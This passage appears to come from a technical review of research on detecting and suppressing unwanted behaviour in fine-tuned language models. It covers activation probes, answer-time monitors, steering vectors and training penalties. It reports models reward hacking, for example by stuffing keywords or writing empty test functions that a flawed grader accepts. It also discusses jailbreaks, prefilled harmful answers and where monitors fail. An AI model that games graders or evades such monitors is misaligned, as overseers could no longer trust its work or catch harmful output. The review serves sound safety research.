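This makes some impressive predictions of behaviour hard to interpret. In one test, Ashok and May gave a model a mixture of malicious and harmless requests, with instructions to refuse the malicious ones. In 83% of cases, the probe confidently predicted whether the model would refuse, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. But a probe that only recognised malicious requests would have done nearly as well, because whether the model refused depended mostly on the type of request.

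Probes can also predict properties of the question better than they predict the model's behaviour. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict how difficult a mathematics problem is for students and how often the model solves it. For the two Qwen2.5-Math models, the rank correlations were 0.85 and 0.87 for human difficulty but 0.64 for the model's success rate.

A fair test of a behaviour probe keeps the type of request fixed. Anthropic's test did this in part, since the coding questions were equally harmless in both years and only the model's response changed. An equivalent test for emergent misalignment would use only harmless questions, sample many answers to each, and check whether the probe predicts the rate of bad answers better than a strong text classifier does.

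## Detecting behaviour while the answer is being written

A probe on the prompt can at best predict how often that prompt gets a bad answer, because the answer also depends on sampling. Each sampled token removes some of the uncertainty about the rest of the answer. If the answer to the bored user begins with "Try a walk", it is less likely to recommend cryptocurrency. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so a monitor that reads activations during the answer can use information that did not exist at the end of prefill.

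As with the divergence curves, a signal there doesn't settle whether fine-tuning changed how the model reads or how it writes.

### How activations change once the answer begins

The activations of answer tokens are not a simple continuation of the prompt's. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 captions of pictures from Wikipedia, asked it to imagine each scene, and let it write 128 tokens. They then checked whether its activations placed two captions close together when a vision model placed the two pictures close together. For each pair $i$ and $j$, they computed

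$$K_{ij} = u_i \cdot u_j, \qquad L_{ij} = v_i \cdot v_j$$

where $u_i$ is the language model's vector for caption $i$ and $v_i$ is the vision model's vector for the picture. A measure called centered kernel alignment gives the agreement between the two tables of similarities, with 1 for a perfect match. The average over the prompt tokens scored 0.184 and the average over the answer tokens scored 0.410. The prompt already contained the whole caption, and the language model never saw the pictures, so writing about the scene made the same information easier to read from the activations.

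Averaging over prompt tokens scored no higher than using the best individual tokens near the end of the prompt, while averaging over answer tokens scored higher than using any individual answer token. The best layers were in the middle of the network for prompt tokens and near the top for answer tokens.

The score changed in phases as the model wrote a generic opening, repeated the request, recalled information and then described the scene. When the researchers inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of an answer, the score jumped before the model had written anything about the picture. The phases disappeared when a different model, OLMo3-7B-Think, processed Qwen's text, so they depend partly on how a model processes its own words.

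This study supports the suspicion that Dong and colleagues' prompt-trained probes lost accuracy in the middle of answers partly because the activations there differ from those in the prompt. However, it measured the meaning of captions, so it doesn't show that harmful behaviour is easier to detect in answer tokens.

### One step into the answer

The monitor that runs earliest in the answer reads the model's activations just after the model has processed the first answer token. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answer prompts from five safety datasets. Three other language models judged each complete answer, and the researchers kept only the answers on which all three agreed. This made the labels more reliable but removed the borderline cases.

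ForeSight first trains a linear classifier on each layer's activations, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. It keeps the activation entries with the largest weights and merges those that rise and fall together across prompts. In one test on Llama, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648. A small neural network then uses the merged values from all layers to predict whether the complete answer will be harmful.

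The researchers report F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of harmful answers that a monitor catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

ForeSight averaged 73.1 out of 100 for Llama and 76.7 for Qwen3 across the five datasets. The best ready-made text monitor, Qwen3Guard-8B, read the first ten answer tokens and scored 61.5 for Llama and 55.1 for Qwen3.

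The result for Qwen3 rests on very few harmful answers. All three judges called only 9 of its 550 answers to the HarmEval dataset harmful. If the published F1 is the average of the scores for harmful and harmless answers, the F1 and accuracy fit a test set of 94 answers, only one of them harmful. ForeSight would have caught that answer and raised one false alarm, which gives its F1 of 83.1. On the CatQA dataset, the figures fit three harmful answers, of which ForeSight caught one. ForeSight's scores on Llama are better evidence because Llama gave far more harmful answers. Those scores fell to between 42 and 59 when the researchers trained ForeSight on one dataset and tested it on the other four.

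Wang and colleagues also argue that the first answer token's activations contain information that the prompt's activations don't. Their classifier, trained on the first answer token, was less accurate when they applied it to the last prompt token. But they didn't retrain it, and a classifier can fail at a new position simply because the activations are distributed differently. A fair comparison would train a second classifier on the last prompt token. Some of ForeSight's errors were false alarms on safe answers to sensitive questions, which suggests that its output depends partly on the request.

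To test for a causal effect, they kept the first token fixed and shifted its activation away from the direction the classifier associates with harm. The share of harmful answers fell from 79.3% to 70.0%. Shifting the activation in a random direction lowered the share to 74.4%, so about half of the reduction may come from disturbing the activation, regardless of direction.

### Putting the assistant header back in

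Further into the answer, the model's activations at the latest token are a poor basis for judging the whole answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that activations are more useful at an assistant header inserted mid-answer, as if a new turn were starting. They copy the conversation, add the header tokens to the copy and run a linear probe on the activations there. If the probe flags them, the program stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model continues the original answer.

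The probe was trained on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, with each answer cut to 500 tokens and activations taken every 25 tokens. On separate validation conversations, probes on the inserted header were more than 99.5% accurate in models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and other families. Probes on the last generated token were substantially less accurate in every family. The word "assistant" was often the best token to probe, and inserting an ordinary line break worked much worse than inserting part of the header.

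A plausible reason is that the latest token's activation has to help choose the next word, which may be "the" in harmful and harmless text alike. At the header, the model is about to start a reply, and safety training has taught it to assess there whether to refuse. This fits the patching experiments by Leong and colleagues, in which the header was the easiest place to change a refusal.

Harmful and harmless conversations also became easier to separate as the answer got longer. In a two-dimensional map of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the two groups overlapped at the end of the prompt. They moved apart at headers inserted later, but not at the last generated tokens.

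For their main test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with every harmful request, then gave the first part of its answers to the models under test as if those models had written it. After 500 such tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases. The probe stopped at least 99.7% of these harmful answers and flagged 0% to 1.8% of the answers on eight sets of harmless questions. Without any probe, they caught 79–94% of the harmful answers by letting the model write up to 20 tokens after the inserted header and stopping if these contained a refusal.

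These tests don't separate harmful answers from harmful requests. The probe can attend to both the request and the answer, and harmful answers always followed harmful requests and harmless answers followed harmless ones. The increase with depth suggests that the answer contributes a good deal, but a better test would include harmful answers to innocent questions, like the bored user's, and refusals of harmful requests.

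The probe also kept working after some later fine-tuning. After 1,000 training steps on harmless instructions, it still caught over 99% of harmful answers that began with 100 supplied tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, it caught about 90% in Gemma 2 and nearly all in Llama 2. The researchers used LoRA with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the setting at which Loos and Eberle's models still relied heavily on their caches. Stronger training could change the activations at the header more, so developers would have to retest the probe after each fine-tuning run.

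### Partial reasoning

Reasoning models give a monitor more time before the final answer. Chan and colleagues studied models that had become less safe as a side effect of other groups fine-tuning them on worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and science. They gave these models only harmful requests, so a monitor could not succeed merely by recognising the type of request.

They cut each chain of reasoning after every sentence and made the model give its final answer from that point. An automated judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The probe read the last layer's activation at the final token of a sentence. The researchers first reduced that activation to 50 numbers to limit memorisation. They compared the probe with monitors that read the text of the reasoning. These are the F1 scores for s1.1-7B, out of 100, with safe answers as the class to detect:

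| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on the text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Guessing at the right rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |

Text monitors did badly partly because the reasoning can suggest a different answer from the one the model gives. In one case, the model wrote that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't help, then gave the instructions anyway. Seven computer science graduate students also did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 cases, and those who had first studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. In interviews, they described relying on misleading cues such as the length of the reasoning.

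The probe's advantage was less clear in other models. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe had the highest F1, but one text classifier had a larger area under the precision-recall curve (61.1, compared with 54.2 for the probe). F1 depends on a single alarm threshold, while the area under the curve covers all of them, so some of the probe's lead in F1 may come from a better-placed threshold.

The probes' predictions improved steadily as the model reasoned. For s1.1-7B, F1 rose from about 50 before the first sentence to between 75 and 80 at the end, and the researchers considered predictions reliable from about halfway through the reasoning. Probes trained on complete chains also worked on partial ones, and did better than probes trained to predict a given number of sentences ahead. This suggests that the outcome is often settled well before the reasoning ends, although the predictions are only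 correlated with the outcome, and later sentences can still change it.

### Reward hacking in fine-tuned models

The studies so far mostly concern whether a model complies with a harmful request. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for a behaviour that fine-tuning had added. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset whose answers exploit a stated scoring rule instead of doing the task well, for example by stuffing in keywords. For each model, they also trained a control adapter on ordinary instructions and four adapters on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking.

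The monitor reads the last four layers at every answer token. A sparse autoencoder turns each activation into features, a further step compresses them, and a linear classifier gives a probability of hacking $p_{t,\ell}$ for token $t$ and layer $\ell$. The monitor then averages over the tokens $T$ and the layers $L$:

$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{\ell \in L} \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} p_{t,\ell}$$

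It flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5. Wilhelm and colleagues trained the classifiers only on the control adapter and the adapter with 100% hacking data, so the mixed adapters were new to the monitor. They compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers and got these F1 scores, here on a scale up to 1:

| Share of hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
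| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

They also asked the models to reason before answering, at four lengths from 64 to 512 tokens, and tracked the monitor's probability throughout the reasoning. The probability was high early and then declined in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. Falcon resembled Qwen when the share of hacking data was low, and had a flatter curve when the share was high. Each model kept the same pattern at all four lengths.

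The classifier could do well by detecting the fine-tuning itself rather than the hacking, because its training labels recorded which adapter had produced an activation, not whether that answer gamed the scoring rule. An honest answer from the hacking adapter counted as a hack. There is good reason to think the classifier can detect fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues measured activation differences and found that narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace even on unrelated text, and that mixing other data into the training set weakens it. A detector of that trace would also give higher scores to adapters trained with more hacking data, as this monitor did. Each adapter also wrote its own answers, so the classifier may have picked up differences in style.

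Agreement with GPT-4o is the best evidence against this explanation, but it is weaker than it looks. If an adapter games the rule in 90% of its answers and the monitor flags all of them, honest ones included, precision is 0.9 and recall is 1. That gives an F1 of about 0.95, even though the monitor hasn't distinguished hacks from honest answers. The perfect scores for the control adapters likewise require only that the monitor never flags them.

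A better test would compare answers from one adapter to see whether those that game the rule score higher than honest ones to similar prompts. Another would run the hacking adapter on questions with nothing to exploit. If the score stayed high, the monitor would be detecting the fine-tuning. That could still help an auditor identify models with suspicious training, but it would not show which answers to stop.

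Similarly, the early peak in Llama and the late peak in Qwen may show when each model starts gaming the rule, or only where in the text the trace of fine-tuning is easiest to detect.

### Prompt monitors and answer monitors

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how often harmful requests get harmful answers in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They had seven models answer the same 6,000 prompts. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 8.5% got a harmful answer from any of the models, and just 18 prompts got one from all seven. The prompt's label matched the answer's in only 50.5% of prompt-answer pairs. Part of this mismatch comes from the definitions, since many of the malicious prompts were attempts to override a system's instructions and didn't ask for anything dangerous.

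Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five text classifiers on prompts with answers, then tested them with and without the answer. For four of the five, precision was 0.46–0.49 with the prompt alone, so more than half of what they flagged was safe. Adding the answer raised precision to 0.58–0.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompt monitors, because none of the classifiers was trained on prompts alone. After reading 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of the score they got from reading all of it.

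**Delay.** A prompt monitor can act before the user sees a word. An answer monitor either lets some text through or makes the user wait while it checks. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, measured how soon different monitors raise the alarm on answers written by Qwen2.5-32B:

| Monitor | Harmful answers caught | Median position of the first alarm | Safe answers flagged |
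|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, rolling average over tokens | 91.3% | 14.3% of the answer | 1.7% |
| Probe, average over tokens | 90.8% | 29.1% | 8.1% |
| Probe, last token only | 61.8% | 25.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, reading the text | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, reading the text | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |

The specialised text monitor was the fastest and caught the most, and the rolling probe had the fewest false alarms. Using the last token alone gave weak results, which agrees with the findings on inserted headers and on averaging.

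When delay doesn't matter, a service can check the complete answer before deciding whether to show it. Guan and colleagues found this the most reliable way to use a probe. They had trained Qwen2.5-14B to resist jailbreaks and then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions, which undid much of that training. Blocking the answers that the probe flagged cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 50.0% to 4.2% and caused few additional refusals of harmless requests.

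Probes add little computation, whether applied to the prompt or the answer, because the model has already computed the activations. *AERIC* (2026) uses only the states that arise during normal decoding and a stored summary of the prompt, with no extra pass through the model. Any-Depth Alignment needs a short extra pass for each inserted header, which took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length. A separate guard model had to reread the text and took nearly 500 milliseconds for an answer of 10,000 tokens. However, guard models also work when the operator has no access to activations.

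**False alarms.** A prompt monitor makes one decision, while an answer monitor may make dozens. If each of $n$ checks independently has a chance $p$ of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a safe answer is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1% and 20 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% if the checks are independent. Successive checks of one answer tend to agree, so the real figure is lower, but the error rate per check is still a poor measure of how many users lose a good answer. Guan and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the threshold from the highest score that each safe answer reaches.

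When harmful answers are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can mean that many flagged answers are harmless. Harmful answers made up 3.7% of those that Mishra and colleagues collected. If the rates in the table held on data with that share of harmful answers, 67% of the answers flagged by the rolling probe would be harmful, compared with 38% for Qwen3Guard.

Prompt monitors can miss disguised requests. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), probes on the last prompt token caught most of the plainly harmful requests but missed many of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. They also flagged harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and lowering the threshold to catch more disguised requests would have flagged more of these. Prompt monitors can also miss attacks in which the attacker writes the first words of the answer, as in the tests of Any-Depth Alignment, because these change the answer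 after the prompt ends. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) argues more generally that a monitor which checks whether activations look benign can miss harm that the context determines afterwards. However, errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported.

An answer monitor can miss harm that comes in the first few words or looks like ordinary advice. Most of these studies define harm as compliance with a harmful request, and the judge in Mishra and colleagues' study labelled each answer by that definition. The cryptocurrency tips for the bored user count as safe under it, so training a monitor on such labels doesn't teach it to flag emergent misalignment, however early or late in the answer it reads.

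## Intervening before generation begins

If the cached prompt carries an unwanted behaviour, an operator can intervene before the model starts to answer. The least selective way is to give the fine-tuned model the original model's cache for the prompt or its prefix. This removed most of the misalignment in several models, but it can also remove refusals that a developer wants to keep. More selective methods change the activations of a few prompt tokens, or change the training so that the behaviour doesn't attach to those tokens.

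### Steering a few prompt tokens

A steering vector is a direction $v$ that software adds to a model's activations at one layer, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha v$$

Many methods intervene at every token of the prompt and the answer. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced PrOSV, a steering vector applied only to a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt.

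Adding a steering vector to prompt tokens at layer 10, for example, changes the keys and values that the layers above compute for those tokens and for any prompt tokens that attend to them. During decoding, the vector acts only through these cached keys and values. But if the last prompt token is steered, the vector also feeds directly into the prediction of the first answer token.

Bao and colleagues tested PrOSV on concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which the model should include in its answer to an unrelated question. For each concept, they trained a vector on 72 instructions, each with an answer that included the concept, and kept the model's weights frozen. Earlier methods needed hundreds of trial answers to find a good strength for each vector, whereas PrOSV learns the strength $\alpha$ together with the vector $v$. The entries of $v$ start at a size proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$,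 where $n$ is the number of entries in the model's activations, and $\alpha$ starts proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. The entries of the added vector therefore start at a size that doesn't depend on the model's width.

A language model graded the answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. These are the best scores for ten concepts:

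| Tokens steered | Gemma 2 9B, concept | Gemma 2 9B, overall | Qwen2.5-32B, concept | Qwen2.5-32B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt and answer tokens | 1.17 | 0.86 | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Whole prompt | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| First four | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Last four | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| First two and last two | 1.14 | 0.92 | 1.33 | 1.16 |

Steering the whole prompt brought the concept into the answer most strongly, even more than steering both the prompt and the answer, but it damaged the rest of the answer. Steering four tokens, split between the start and end of the prompt, gave the best balance between the strength of the concept and the quality of the rest of the answer. The prompts averaged only 17 tokens for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, so four tokens were about a quarter of the prompt or more.

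On a larger set of concepts, PrOSV scored 0.905 with Gemma 2 9B and 1.102 with Qwen2.5-32B. A vector trained in the same way but applied to all tokens scored 0.886 and 0.982. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.075 and 1.060, so on Gemma it worked better than either vector.

The difference was much larger for general ability. Bao and colleagues had the steered models solve school mathematics problems, with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, and also scored how well the steering still worked:

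| Method | Gemma 2 2B, accuracy | Gemma 2 2B, steering score | Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-32B, steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | – | 97.0% | – |
| Instruction in the prompt | 61.0% | 1.03 | 93.4% | 1.47 |
| Vector at all tokens | 10.7% | 0.66 | 6.6% | 0.75 |
| PrOSV | 50.5% | 0.36 | 78.2% | 1.04 |

With Qwen, PrOSV steered better than the vector at all tokens and preserved far more of the model's ability. With Gemma, it also preserved more ability but steered only about half as well. Some of that preserved ability may simply reflect the weaker steering, because four tokens have less influence in a prompt of 1,000.

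Bao and colleagues also report a 37-fold saving in computation. In their example, the prompt has 20 tokens and the answer has 128, so steering every token takes 148 additions of the vector, while PrOSV takes four. This saving is negligible because each addition takes about 4,000 operations, while a seven-billion-parameter model needs about 13 billion to process one token. PrOSV saves more when compared with putting a steering instruction in the prompt, since a 100-token instruction would account for over 80% of the prefill computation in this example.

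These results do not show that PrOSV can suppress a behaviour that fine-tuning has added, because the experiments steered ordinary chat models to mention particular subjects. When the user's message told the model to avoid the subject, the most robust method was applying a vector at full strength to every token, which suggests that steering only a few tokens is easier to override. A developer also cannot take a vector that suppresses misalignment at every token and apply it only to the prompt, because Bao and colleagues found that the best directions for the two uses differ.

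How the model was trained also matters. Loos and Eberle's strongly trained models kept refusing harmless requests even when given the original model's prompt cache. If restoring that cache doesn't stop a behaviour, moving the entries for a few tokens back towards their original values is unlikely to. The vector would have to push them well past those values, which would be more likely to harm the rest of the answer.

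### Steering the last prompt token or the answer

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, compared four places to apply a steering vector. They took the average difference between activations with and without a concept, and raised the strength of this vector until most answers became incoherent. These are the strengths at which that happened:

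| Tokens steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All answer tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and answer tokens | 3 | 3 |

Steering at the last prompt token could be 10 to 16 times as strong as steering across the whole prompt before it damaged the answers. This doesn't show that the last token is the best place to intervene, because a vector at a single token may need the extra strength to have any effect. The answers were also at most 32 tokens long, so the test would miss damage that builds up over a longer answer.

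Gao and colleagues mainly studied why the same vector works on some prompts and fails on others. They argue that this happens because a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. Adding one concept therefore also adds some of the others, which may help or hinder the intended effect, depending on what the prompt already contains. They show mathematically that different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference in activations, so one can't tell from the difference which mixture is present.

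To test this, they recorded how strong the steering had to be before the concept appeared in each answer. Prompts with similar activation differences did not need similar strengths (correlation −0.034). Steering with one fixed vector before generation is therefore likely to fail on some prompts, and the operator may be unable to tell which ones beforehand.

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) asked how many tokens need steering. Their program adds the steering vector at each token with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering a random half of the tokens reduced toxic language over 95% as much as steering all of them. When the goal was to make the text sound fearful or sad, steering 70% of the tokens achieved over 75% of the full effect. Text quality declined as the share of steered tokens rose. The best steering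 strength per token was higher when fewer tokens were steered.

They also tried steering only an opening window of 32 or 64 tokens, which seemed to work less well. At $p = 0.5$, steering random tokens was about twice as effective at making Llama's text sound fearful as steering a 32-token window. But for the window, the program randomly decided once per text whether to steer, so half of the texts received no steering, which alone could account for a twofold difference. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well steering the opening of every text would work.

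### Steering only where the answer needs it

Adding the same vector at every answer token imitates the effect of an instruction poorly. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had models answer with an added instruction, such as one to be sycophantic. They then ran the models on the same answers without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some answer tokens and close to zero at others.

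An instruction acts on the answer through the cache, so this also suggests how an edit to the prompt would act. The edit is the same for the whole answer, but each answer token has its own query and draws on the edited keys and values to a different degree. Steering during decoding needs some other way to choose the strength at each token. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a small function to estimate it from the activation:

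$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha \max(0,\; w \cdot h_i + b)\, v$$

The vector $w$ and the constant $b$ determine which tokens receive the vector $v$, and how much of it. This method steered more effectively than existing ones on three benchmarks, especially when the researchers required highly coherent answers.

A simpler rule uses a probe and a threshold. Let $u$ be a direction of length one along which honest text scores higher than dishonest text, and let $\tau$ be the lowest acceptable score. The program then applies

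$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \max(0,\; \tau - u \cdot h_i)\, u$$

If the threshold is 2, the rule raises a score of 1.5 by 0.5 and leaves a score of 3 unchanged. This kind of steering can respond to text generated after prefill. If the model starts an honest answer and drifts into a lie after 200 tokens, the rule can act at that point, whereas an edit to the prompt is fixed before the answer begins. The rule acts the same way whether the drop in the score comes from the cache or from the fine-tuned weights. It fails if the model can lie without scoring low, as does a probe used as a monitor.

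### Protecting the template tokens during training

Developers who control the fine-tuning can try to keep a behaviour out of the template tokens from the start. The paper that proposed the Piggyback Hypothesis includes a method for this called TReFT. During fine-tuning, it penalises changes to the keys and values of the template tokens. In general form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i \in T} \left[ D\big(k_i^{\ell},\, k_{i}^{\ell,\text{original}}\big) + D\big(v_i^{\ell},\, v_{i}^{\ell,\text{original}}\big) \right]$$

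Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual loss on the answer, $T$ is the set of protected template tokens, $\ell$ indexes the layers, $D$ measures the distance between two vectors, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can still lower the loss by changing how the model processes the user's message or the answer.

The researchers wanted the model to learn the narrow behaviour in the dataset without showing it on other topics. They fine-tuned it on bad advice, so success means a low alignment score in the training domain and a high one elsewhere. Their measure, EM-F1, is the harmonic mean of $100 - A_{\text{domain}}$ and $A_{\text{general}}$, where each $A$ is an average alignment score out of 100.

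For Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary fine-tuning on bad legal advice, alignment was 13.3 on legal questions and 47.5 on general ones:

$$\frac{2 \times (100 - 13.3) \times 47.5}{(100 - 13.3) + 47.5} = 61.4$$

With TReFT, the scores were 27.7 and 85.6:

$$\frac{2 \times (100 - 27.7) \times 85.6}{(100 - 27.7) + 85.6} = 78.4$$

General alignment rose by 38.1 points, but the model also learned the legal behaviour less fully. That behaviour was bad advice in these experiments, but a similar loss could matter in ordinary use, where the behaviour would be a skill the developer wants.

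Penalising changes at the tokens of the user's message, rather than the template, blocked the intended learning too. PrefillShare models could learn mathematics and programming while the prompt's cache stayed fixed because they have a separate copy of the weights for writing. Here the same matrices process the prompt and the answer. The template consists of a few tokens that hardly vary, so protecting them leaves the matrices mostly free to change. But user messages contain all sorts of words, and keeping their keys and values fixed leaves little room to change how the model processes its answer.

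Loos and Eberle see their results as support for training methods that restrict changes at particular tokens, but the results also suggest two ways such methods could fail. Qwen3-8B's misalignment depended on template tokens in the assistant header, so if the penalty covers only the prefix, the behaviour may attach to the header instead. If the learning rate is high, the new weights may produce the behaviour even with a normal prompt cache. This second risk may be smaller for misalignment, which depended on the cache even in the fully fine-tuned models.

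A penalty can also push training towards another solution. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, misalignment returned with longer training even though the penalised features stayed suppressed. TReFT penalises keys and values instead of features, but the same could happen if training can lower the loss by changing something else.

### Preserving the default persona

Persona-preserving regularization (PPR) constrains what the model says instead of particular keys and values. Zhao and colleagues designed it to stop a behaviour learned under one system prompt from spreading to others. While the model learns the task under the training prompt, a penalty keeps its answers under the default prefix close to the original model's. For training on example answers, the loss is

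$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid s_{\text{default}}, x) \,\big\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{\text{default}}, x) \big) \Big]$$

where $x$ is a user's message, $s_{\text{default}}$ is the default prefix and $p_\theta$ is the model in training.

They tested this on models trained as "a helpful assistant", the prompt from which behaviours had spread widely. The table gives the rate of each behaviour under that prompt and, after the slash, the average under other prompts:

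| Behaviour and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With PPR |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins, Qwen3-4B | 56.0% / 39.4% | 61.0% / 4.5% |
| Mentioning goblins, Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% / 50.5% | 64.0% / 6.1% |
| Reward hacking, Qwen3-4B | 69.0% / 69.5% | 74.2% / 10.7% |
| Reward hacking, Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% / 87.1% | 86.7% / 24.5% |

The penalty applied only under the default prefix, but the behaviour became rarer under many prompts that training never included. Mixing in the original model's answers under the default prefix worked about as well as the penalty. Neither method removed the behaviour under the training prompt, so anyone who supplies that prompt can still trigger it.

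The results were different in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. The model could define its own test function, and the grader gave full marks if the function ran without an error, even if it tested nothing. They counted an answer as reward hacking if it used this loophole and its solution was wrong. They tested each model with four system prompts, one of which forbade such tricks:

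| Training method | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, default prefix | Reward hacking, all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 43.3% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 43.3% | 42–55% |
| With a standard KL penalty | 40.7% | 42.0% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 40.0% | 23–45% |
| With PPR | 44.2% | 45.1% | at most 0.2% |

The standard penalty keeps the model close to the original under the training prompt itself. This stopped the hacking but prevented most of the improvement. PPR stopped nearly all of the hacking and kept most of the gain in accuracy, though that gain was only a few points and varied between runs.

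PPR suppressed the hacking even under the training prompt, where no penalty applied. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to find the loophole before it can be rewarded for using it. If PPR makes hacking less likely under every prompt, the model rarely tries it and training has little to reinforce. Training on example answers, by contrast, teaches the behaviour directly, whether or not the model would have tried it. By the same reasoning, PPR could fail in reinforcement learning if the loophole is easy to find. These experiments cover only one model and one loophole.

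PPR doesn't require a developer to know which tokens carry the behaviour. Because it compares outputs, it should also limit a behaviour that the new weights produce during decoding. For the same reason, a high learning rate should be less of a problem than for TReFT. PPR's weakness is that it depends on the choice of prompts. If the training prompt is the default prefix, the penalty works directly against the task and becomes much like the standard penalty. If the training prompt evokes a persona far from the default, Zhao and colleagues' theory implies that the default persona changes little anyway, so preserving it may do little to stop the behaviour under that prompt or similar ones.

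### Masking the words that teach the behaviour

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, instead looked for the words in the training answers that cause emergent misalignment. They began with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. For each answer token in 6,849 training examples, they measured how much fine-tuning had raised its log-probability:

$$s_i = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{original}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

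Five percent of the tokens accounted for 32% of the increase. Most of the high-scoring words were not medical terms. Many expressed unwarranted confidence, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", or played down a risk, such as "just" and "unnecessary". This could be partly because fine-tuning raises the probability of unlikely words most. When Masud and Parvez compared tokens that had been equally likely under the original model, the confident words remained over-represented in Llama, but the pattern mostly disappeared in Qwen2.5.

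They then fine-tuned new, smaller models on the same examples but left the highest-scoring 40% of answer tokens out of the loss. The text stayed the same, so the model still read those words as context. It just wasn't trained to produce them. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to eight questions unrelated to medicine:

| Answer tokens in the loss | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
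| All | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| All but a random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| All but the highest-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The random mask removed as many tokens, but the other mask removed far more of what the model had to learn, because the highest-scoring tokens also tend to have the highest loss. The masked models may have stayed aligned partly because they learned less of the bad advice. On new examples of bad advice, the masked Llama model had a perplexity of 12.5, compared with 6.3 after full training (lower is better). Most of the increase was on the kinds of words the mask had targeted, and the increase on medical terms was much smaller (5.4 compared with 3.9). This is some evidence that the model still learned the medical content, but it doesn't show how often the model would give bad medical advice.

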